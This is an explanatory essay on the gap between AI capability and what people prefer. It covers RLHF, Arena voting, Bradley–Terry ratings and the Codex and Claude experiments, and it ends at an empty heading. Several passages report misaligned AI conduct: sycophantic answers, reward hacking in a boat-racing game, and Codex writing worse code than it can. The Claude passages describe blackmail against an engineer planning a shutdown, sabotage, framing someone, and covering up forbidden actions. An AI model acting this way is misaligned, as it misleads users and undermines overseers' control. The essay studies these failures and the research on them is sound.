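# Capability and human preference in AI: whether preference benchmarks can measure the gap

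## What capability, preference and alignment mean

An AI model's capability is what it can do when people prompt it, give it tools or train it to do its best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A capable model can be poorly aligned. For example, it may write a flattering answer when it could have written an accurate one. The preference gap is the difference between the outputs a model produces and those people would prefer among the outputs it can produce.

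An obvious way to look for that gap is to show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. Researchers do this on a large scale, and public leaderboards rank models by the results. Developers also train models on these kinds of judgements, so it helps to know how that training works before asking what people's choices can reveal.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues the text it is given.

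*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but only Tülu gave it in a form that someone asking the question would want.

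This further training is called post-training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out the method that later assistants built on. They started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This training is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning.

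Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model: a second language model that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, meant to predict which output a person would prefer. Training minimises, on average over all pairs,

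$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other output, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if $y_w$ scores 2 points higher. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into ratings on leaderboards, has the same form. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the contractor's choice, whether or not that choice was right.

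In the last step, the model generated answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model strongly optimised for its scores can produce answers that score well without being good. This way of training a model towards outputs that raters prefer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

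The reward model was a decent but far from perfect stand-in for human choices. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some contractors. The models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Contractors preferred the finished model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the researchers gave the large GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples, the large InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. The prompt brought out something GPT-3 could already do, so part of what contractors had disliked was not a lack of ability. Researchers call this elicitation, which means prompting, sampling or training a model to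 show its best.

RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check of correctness. Lambert assigns the methods rough roles: instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, RLHF shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down, and verifiable rewards improve performance on tasks that can be checked automatically.

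It is an open question how much post-training adds ability and how much it only draws out ability the model already has. As evidence for drawing out, Lambert cites OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed only the post-training. But he expects this view to hold mainly for light post-training, and no longer for the leading models, whose developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Either way, what a model "can do" depends on how much effort goes into getting it to do it.

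### Two kinds of benchmark

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides benchmarks into those scored against a ground truth, which is a standard that makes an answer right or wrong, and those scored by human preference or an approximation of it.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a capability benchmark, a test that scores answers against known solutions or automatic checks. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question asks for the number of paired tendons supported by a small paired bone near a hummingbird's tail. An answer is correct if it matches the number the expert supplied. The organisers excluded open-ended questions and those requiring subjective interpretation, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In early 2025 the best model scored 8.0% on the full set, and scores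 have since risen well above that.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a preference benchmark, which means that people, or a stand-in for them, judge which output is better. A visitor to the website types any prompt and gets two answers side by side from models that the site has picked. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting for one, calling a tie or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the visitor has voted. This kind of choice between two outputs for the same prompt is called a pairwise vote. Chiang and colleagues chose it because a large and changing public would struggle to apply one marking scheme consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like more.

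In 2025, Lambert gave two models a prompt that suits this format: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One model wrote about a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other based its poem on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory, which makes every lap feel new. The prompt has no answer key, and two sensible readers could vote for different poems.

Much of what people ask of language models has no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted and found that about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% were classification or question answering. Tests that use only questions with an answer key leave out most of that use.

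The drawback of a vote is that it only compares the answers on offer. Lambert points out that people often choose the better answer rather than a correct one, and both may be wrong. The "both are bad" button helps only when the visitor notices that they are. This hardly matters for poems, but it matters a good deal for requests that depend on facts but have no answer key, such as a request for advice.

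### What "preference" can mean

Suppose a café owner wants to open a second café with a loan secured on her house. She pastes her business plan into a chatbot and asks whether it is sound. Answer A calls the plan strong, praises the location and adds a neat list of marketing ideas. Answer B correctly points out that the forecast leaves out wages for the second café's staff, and that with them the new café would lose money every month.

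She reads both and votes for A on the spot, because it is warmer and B's objection looks to her like a quibble. A is an example of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, and her vote counts in its favour.

The next day her accountant goes through the forecast and finds the missing wages. When she sees the same two answers again, she picks B. Her taste hasn't changed, but she has now had the facts checked.

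Chiang and colleagues have some evidence on how much these two choices differ. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students did not see the models' names, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking the answers with outside resources such as a search engine before judging. The site's visitors agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed the shortfall mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The stronger model also did better when answers were checked. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of visitors' votes, but in 87% and 89% of the two experts' verdicts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, because the experts were different people who had not written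 the prompts. They probably knew more about the facts and less about what the visitor wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their contractors, who had to guess a user's intention from the prompt alone.

What people say they want can differ from what they vote for. If asked beforehand, the café owner might have said, "Be blunt, I need to know what's wrong with it." She would have meant it and still voted for A five minutes later. Raters' votes also depend on what researchers tell them to look for. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The same contractor could therefore judge the same pair of answers differently under the two sets of instructions.

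Last, there is what serves her interests. This is usually what she would choose after checking, but not always. She might know every figure, accept that the café will probably fail, and still want to open it to outdo her brother. An answer that helps her do so satisfies a fully informed preference, but she may lose the house as a result.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes finer distinctions. He considers six candidates for what an AI system should align with and finds problems with each.

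- **Instructions.** The system does what the person tells it to do. The trouble is literalism. Gabriel's examples are King Midas and an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. A chatbot told to find faults in the café plan could list forty spelling mistakes.
- **Expressed intentions.** The system does what the person means, so it looks for the faults that matter. But people can form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful.
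- **Revealed preferences.** The system does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer. Behaviour is at least observable. However, many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them or others. Preferences also adapt to circumstances: someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little.
- **Informed preferences.** The system does what the person would want if they were rational and informed. Nobody can observe this directly, so someone has to decide how to correct the choices people really make. And full information is compatible with bad ends, as in the case of the café owner and her brother.
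- **Interests.** The system does what is objectively best for the person. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of well-being, which includes health, security and relationships. But something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it, and one person's interests can conflict with another's.
- **Values.** The system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. If the second café could break even only by underpaying its staff, this is where the staff would count. It leaves open which values to use and who gets to choose them.

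Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, and he thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people who disagree about morality to choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes to treat values as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are merely a means to something else. Researchers could at least ask people about these criteria. The objection seems fair for anyone who has to build a measurement, though it also applies to interests and, to a lesser degree, to informed preferences.

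A pairwise vote is closest to a revealed preference, and few writers on alignment think revealed preferences are enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus against relying on them alone, because a person's click on a link may neither benefit them nor reflect their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things and can serve as a proxy for them, but should not themselves be the target. If that is right, votes are worth collecting, and the remaining question is how good a proxy they are and when they mislead.

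The measurement problem is that a vote records the choice a person makes on the spot, while claims that a model is aligned usually concern what people would choose after checking, what they meant to ask for, or what is good for them.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. Readers of a leaderboard get no such warning. Suppose a chatbot can write both A and B, and gives the café owner A. Her vote would show no preference gap, since A was the answer she liked best, but the choice she makes after seeing her accountant would show one, and she could lose the house as a result.

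## The argument that a capable model may not do what people prefer

Models often give bad answers because they aren't capable enough yet. The argument for a preference gap is that some bad answers have a different cause, which more capability alone would not remove. The chatbot in the café example, for instance, was able to write the honest answer but gave the flattering one.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, put this argument in a form that researchers can test. They introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing computer code, and in an appendix they asked when Codex's bad code reflects something other than a lack of skill. They count a model as misaligned if three things hold:

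1. The model gives output B where the user would prefer output A.
2. The model is capable of giving A.
3. The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Suppose a user wants A and the model produces B. If the model could have produced A, lack of skill doesn't explain the failure, and if it could also tell that the user wanted A, neither does a misunderstanding. The remaining explanation is that training left the model inclined to produce B. Chen and colleagues offered these as sufficient conditions for misalignment and expected others to improve on them. They avoided the more natural definition, that an aligned model intends to do what the user wants, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything.

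The argument depends heavily on what "capable" means. Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than it saw in pretraining, or by some other technique that draws on ability the model already has. Success at a harder task that includes the first one also counts, so a model that reliably repairs a bug is also capable of finding it.

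### Buggy code in the prompt

Codex learned to predict the next token in 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, where programmers share both good and bad code. A model that does this well will match the quality of the code it is continuing. Chen and colleagues therefore expected Codex to write worse code than it could whenever the code it was given was poor.

To test this, they used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests. For 30 of these, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug that causes a wrong answer but no error. One function should list the planets between two given planets. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet named is nearer the Sun.

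Codex models of several sizes then attempted all 158 problems. Some prompts began with three other problems and their solutions, which were either all correct or all buggy, while others had no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little. Even with no examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it did with correct ones. Because the problems stayed the same, the results with correct examples show what the model could do.

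The gap widens as models get larger. A larger model is better at writing code, but it is also better at recognizing the quality of the surrounding code and matching it, which is what its training rewarded. The gap can therefore widen even if larger models write better code in every condition.

Chen and colleagues raised the main objection, that the buggy examples may have left the model unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of such bugs and Codex had been trained on many of them. That seems a fair reply, but their evidence that Codex could identify what the user wanted is weaker. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction to write correct code, but did not report testing this.

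The experiment could also use automatic tests in place of the user's preference, because anyone who asks for a function wants one that works. Few other experiments have this advantage, and no such test exists for the café owner's question.

### Turning the definition into a number

Suppose each of 100 tasks has an output that people would want. A model produces that output on 50 tasks when people simply ask, and on 80 when researchers use the best prompts and other elicitation methods they can find. Of the 50 tasks the model fails by default, 30 count as part of the preference gap, because it could have produced the output people wanted. The other 20 count as inability.

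This assumes that elicitation never makes the model fail a task it already did well. If the special prompts led it to succeed on 35 more tasks but fail 5 it had done well before, the total would still be 80, but the model would have shown that it can do 85. The gap would then be 35 and the inability 15. Researchers therefore need results for each task as well as totals.

Even the best elicitation gives only a lower bound on capability, since a success shows that the model can do a task, while a failure may only show that nobody has found the right prompt. Write $D$ for the share of tasks done well by default, $E$ for the share done well under the best elicitation so far, and $C$ for the share the model could do. Then

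$$E \le C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E - D \le C - D .$$

The measured gap, $E - D$, is at most the true gap, and the measured inability, $1 - E$, is at least the true inability. If someone later finds a prompt that raises $E$ from 80% to 90%, the same model's measured gap will rise to 40 percentage points and its measured inability will fall to 10%.

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems in the main test set with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2%. This 41-point difference does not clearly show a gap between what the model could do and what it did, because the automatic tests had to pick out the correct attempts. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% on one attempt and 77.5% when the tests chose among 100. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest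 average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%. The model often produced a correct program among its 100 attempts, but its own probabilities were a poor guide to which one was correct.

So the lower bound holds only if elicitation doesn't add ability the model lacks. With enough random attempts, even a very weak model will produce a correct short program. Fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions may teach the model something new. A gap measured in either way would be too large, so any report of such a gap should give the number of attempts, how one was chosen, and the amount of extra training.

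The subtraction also leaves out whether the model could tell what the user wanted. If the café owner's accountant gets a better answer by adding "check whether any wages are missing", part of the improvement comes from the accountant's knowledge. An instruction such as "look for serious mistakes" supplies much less of that knowledge.

People's votes can measure this gap if raters compare a model's ordinary output with its elicited output. A leaderboard usually compares one model's ordinary output with another's, which mixes gap and inability together. Take two invented models:

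| | Done well by default | Done well under best elicitation | Preference gap | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| Model Y | 50 | 80 | 30 | 20 |

X would probably win the vote, even though Y is capable of doing more of what people want. Y falls much further short of its capability than X does, and the ranking would not show this.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

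In the best-known case of preference diverging from capability, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The tuning used very little data compared with pretraining, so by the standard of Chen and colleagues, much of the improvement counts as ability the model already had.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The tests included SQuAD and DROP, in which a model answers questions about a given passage; HellaSwag, in which it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text; and a French-to-English translation test. They reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training, and raters liked the resulting model just as much, but some of the losses remained.

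Raters thus preferred a model that had got worse at things they weren't asking about. A gap can shrink either because the model does more of what it can or because it becomes able to do less. A developer who reports a smaller gap should therefore show that the score under elicitation hasn't fallen.

### Judging and writing

Researchers can ask a model to judge outputs, which directly tests whether it can tell which one people want. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares what models favour when judging text with what they favour when writing it.

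In their main experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, they looked at features such as length, faithfulness to the intent of the post and use of words not found in it. For each feature they computed

$$\frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the preferred summary had more of the feature, $D$ the number in which it had less, and $T$ the number of ties. A score of 1 means the preferred summary always had more of the feature.

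They did this for human choices and for models in two roles: judges, which chose between two existing summaries, and writers, which produced summaries meant to earn marks from 1 to 5. For the writers, the researchers treated the higher-marked summary in each pair as the model's preference. They then ranked the features by score and compared each model's ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

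GPT-4o scored 0.822 as a judge but only 0.156 as a writer. The best writer, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.289. Human choices were most strongly associated with matching the post's intent and level of formality, at about 0.6 each. When GPT-4o wrote, length had the highest score, at 0.978. People also slightly disliked words that weren't in the post, while GPT-4o used more of them in the summaries it meant to score highly.

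Some of the contrast between the judging and writing scores may come from the method, because the scores are based on different texts and asking for summaries worth 1 to 5 marks encourages the model to vary their length. Oh and colleagues did check that summaries written for a 5 most resembled what several models, including GPT-4o, write when simply asked for a summary. A high tau also doesn't make a model a reliable judge of single cases. GPT-4o, for example, agreed with the human choice on 78% of pairs.

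Recognising a good summary is also easier than writing one, so Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o compare two drafts and explain its choice, then gave the explanation to the writing model for a revision. When GPT-4o was also the writing model, the changes matched human priorities with a tau of 0.45, against −0.07 and −0.29 for two ways of revising without the explanation. Llama and Tülu models also improved, but by less. GPT-4o could write at least part of what it could recognise, but didn't do so by default. The test covered 100 posts, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

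### When the model knows more than the people judging it

People can judge a summary of a post by reading the post. In 2021, alignment researchers discussed the harder case of health advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on a forum. But when asked a medical question, it tended to respond like a random internet user. If the model contains more medical knowledge than the people training it have, it is unclear how they can get its best advice or recognize it.

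One proposal is "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people, and the less skilled group tries to train it to the standard of the more skilled one. For example, people who speak only English could train a model to translate from French, with help from other models, and bilingual speakers would check the result. The more skilled group must stay out of the training and only assess how much the others missed.

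Sceptics replied that training on human judgement alone tends to produce answers that look good to the judge. They compared it to a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but hires a lawyer to write it. The contract usually turns out worse than if she had known the law herself. Some also doubted that GPT-3 contained the good advice at all. A model trained to imitate everyone might learn both sound medicine and nonsense without distinguishing between them, in which case no prompt would bring out the sound medicine.

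Both replies affect the measurement. Raters who can't recognise the better output will miss the gap, as the café owner did before her accountant stepped in.

### Do better models simply please people more?

Codex and GPT-3 were text predictors that nobody had trained to please users, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so someone could accept all the evidence so far and still argue that the gap closes on its own as models improve. That argument has some merit. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", although its author remains very worried about future ones.

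Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report a similar trend at OpenAI. They scored models on realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. The overall score rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, but recent models remained weaker at accepting correction and at being open about their own reasoning and uncertainty.

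A new model can produce better outputs than an old one and still have a larger gap between what it does by default and what it can do with elicitation. Suppose the old model does well on 50 tasks by default and 80 with elicitation, while the new one does well on 60 and 95. Users will be happier with the new model, but the gap has grown from 30 tasks to 35.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates conduct from general progress better than any comparison of old and new models. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations that rewarded the beneficial traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage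 points higher. Its scores were statistically significantly higher on 30 tests and lower on 3. Some of these tests also measure knowledge, but a general difference in capability is unlikely to explain the improvement, because 95% of the training was the same.

If general capability drove good conduct, models should also rank in much the same order on every alignment test. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between these tests was only 0.107. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that this is still higher than chance would produce and take it as a sign of some shared tendency, but a correlation this low means the tendency is weak.

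The objection is right that default behaviour has improved. Much of the improvement seems to come from training aimed at behaviour, so the next question is how broadly that training affects what models do.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can train a model on only some of the situations it will meet. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", speaking for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

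Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. When Jagadeesh and colleagues limited their special 5% of data to health conversations, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including ones for deception and cheating in code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to counter ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

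The content of the training seems to account for much of the difference. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude works as an agent, acting over many steps with tools such as email. In one, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

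The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. However, training on scenarios so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

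Training worked better on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when Claude did not rewrite each answer in a final step to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

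Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. On their account, when Claude was given a dramatic scene full of emails and secrets, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In one scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. If they are right, this failure is much the same as Codex's, except that Claude's prompt contained a dramatic story and Codex's contained buggy code.

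It is hard to predict from the training examples alone what a model will learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different statement of how it should behave, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The two models ended up with different values.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never been trained on such scenarios. The two models would have looked about equally safe on the blackmail test alone.

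## Collecting votes and turning them into ratings

Measuring a preference gap with human judgements starts with collecting comparisons. Arena has the largest collection. It began in April 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and took its present name in January 2026.

### How Arena collects votes

A visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, the visitor votes, and the site shows the models' names. The design of these steps affects what we can learn from the votes.

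The site suggests no prompts, because Chiang and colleagues wanted a varied set that resembled real use. When they sorted the early prompts by topic, they found 600 clusters, including poetry, coding and medical questions. The largest cluster held only 1% of the prompts. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Most conversations were short, and the average length was 1.3 turns.

Chiang and colleagues had the site favour pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. A vote between a strong model and a very weak one adds little, because the result is largely predictable. In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The saving was small for the overall ratings, which needed 16,400 votes with this method and 17,200 with random pairing.

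Hiding the models' names stops people from voting based on reputation, but a model can still reveal its identity by mentioning its name or its maker, so the researchers filtered out conversations that contained such words. They also tested a way to detect visitors whose votes differ from earlier votes on the same pairs, using 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. The stricter of two settings caught 13 of the people in the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

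By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on some 50 models. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The vote total may cover more than the text leaderboard, since Arena now also compares images, video, web pages and other outputs. It had also described a tool in February as built on "5+ million real-world votes", far fewer than 82 million. Arena is now a business with annualised revenue of $100 million. It sells evaluations to companies, including developers whose models it ranks, and by April 2025 it had tested more than 300 models before their release.

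### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena rates models with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which takes the strength of each model's opponents into account. Ranking models only by the share of votes they win would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents.

The model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, then A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1. This holds if each model has a single positive strength $s$ and the odds that A beats B are $s_A / s_B$. The probability that A wins is then

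$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

Adding is easier than multiplying, so Arena reports a rating $R$ on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, with $s = 10^{R/400}$. Substituting this gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points gives a predicted chance of $1/(1 + 10^{-100/400})$, or about 0.64.

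| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These win rates exclude ties, and they show that many leaderboard leads are modest. A model that leads by 35 points still loses about 45 of every 100 decided votes.

Reward models use the same formula, with one unit of reward corresponding to about 174 rating points. But a reward model scores each answer, while Arena gives each model a single rating for all prompts.

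To find the ratings, a computer looks for the values under which the votes that people cast were most likely. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, it maximises the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

Ratings are easy to calculate for two models. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the best-fit win probability is 0.64, which corresponds to a rating lead of $400 \log_{10}(64/36)$, or about 100 points.

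With three models, the votes may not fit the formula. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in only 60 of 100. The first two results imply that A beats C about 76% of the time. No set of ratings can match all three results, so the computer finds a compromise that puts A 57 points above B and B 57 points above C.

| Pair | Share of votes won | Share the ratings predict |
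|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64% | 58% |
| B against C | 64% | 58% |
| A against C | 60% | 66% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, although they give each model the right total number of wins. A single rating per model cannot represent this pattern, which real models can produce if, for example, C is good at the things A does badly.

The compromise also depends on how many votes each pair has. If the site had collected ten times as many votes on A against B as on any other pair, that result would dominate the fit. Arena deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability that the site chose that pair. Votes on rarely shown pairs therefore count for more, and the ratings come out roughly as they would if the site had shown all pairs equally often.

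Arena originally used Elo ratings, as chess does. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published its first leaderboard in the blog post *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings*. After each vote, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of a language model stays the same. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that an Elo score never settles on a model's true rating, while a score fitted to all the votes together does, if a true rating exists.

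Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues compared several rating systems after noticing that Elo could give inconsistent rankings. They fitted each system to part of the votes and checked it against the rest. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Glicko, a system used in competitive video games, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry was also accurate, but only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. This is a concern for Arena because new models start with few votes. In December 2025 Arena published its ranking code, Arena-Rank, which includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with few votes fairly.

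The code is open source and includes an example that fits ratings to about 140,000 public votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, argues that this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the method, but they can't recompute the published ratings exactly because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes.

### How precise the ratings are

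A different set of voters on a different day would have produced slightly different ratings, so Arena reports 95% confidence intervals. If Arena collected new votes and recomputed the intervals many times, about 95% of them would contain the true rating.

For two models with $n$ votes between them and a win rate of $p$, the interval extends roughly

$$\pm\; 1.96 \times \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

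points either side of the estimated lead. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, its lead is 100 points, give or take 71. With 10,000 votes and the same win rate it is 100 give or take 7. To show that a model with a 35-point lead is really ahead takes about 380 direct votes, while a 5-point lead takes more than 18,000.

Chiang and colleagues considered two ways of computing the intervals for many models at once. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the existing votes at random, refits the ratings each time and measures how much they vary. The sandwich estimate uses a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong. They chose the sandwich estimate because it gave narrower intervals when there were many votes. If the assumption is wrong, though, the interval describes only the best compromise among the pairs, as in the example of A, B and C, and no interval can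 measure how well that compromise predicts a particular pair.

The intervals also determine how Arena ranks models. The original design gave each model the best rank its interval allowed, so several could share first place. Since November 2025 Arena has instead listed models strictly by rating and shown a "rank spread" beside each, running from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Take three invented models:

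| | Rating | Interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1500 | 1494 to 1506 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Model Q | 1495 | 1487 to 1503 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Model R | 1480 | 1475 to 1485 | 3 | 3 |

P ranks first, but Q could be better, because their intervals overlap. R's interval lies entirely below the other two, so it can only rank third. The rank column alone doesn't show that the evidence separates Q from R more clearly than it separates P from Q.

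More votes narrow the confidence intervals around the ratings, but they don't correct for unrepresentative voters. If most voters enjoy flattery, flattery will still raise a model's rating, even with ten million votes.

### What a rating depends on

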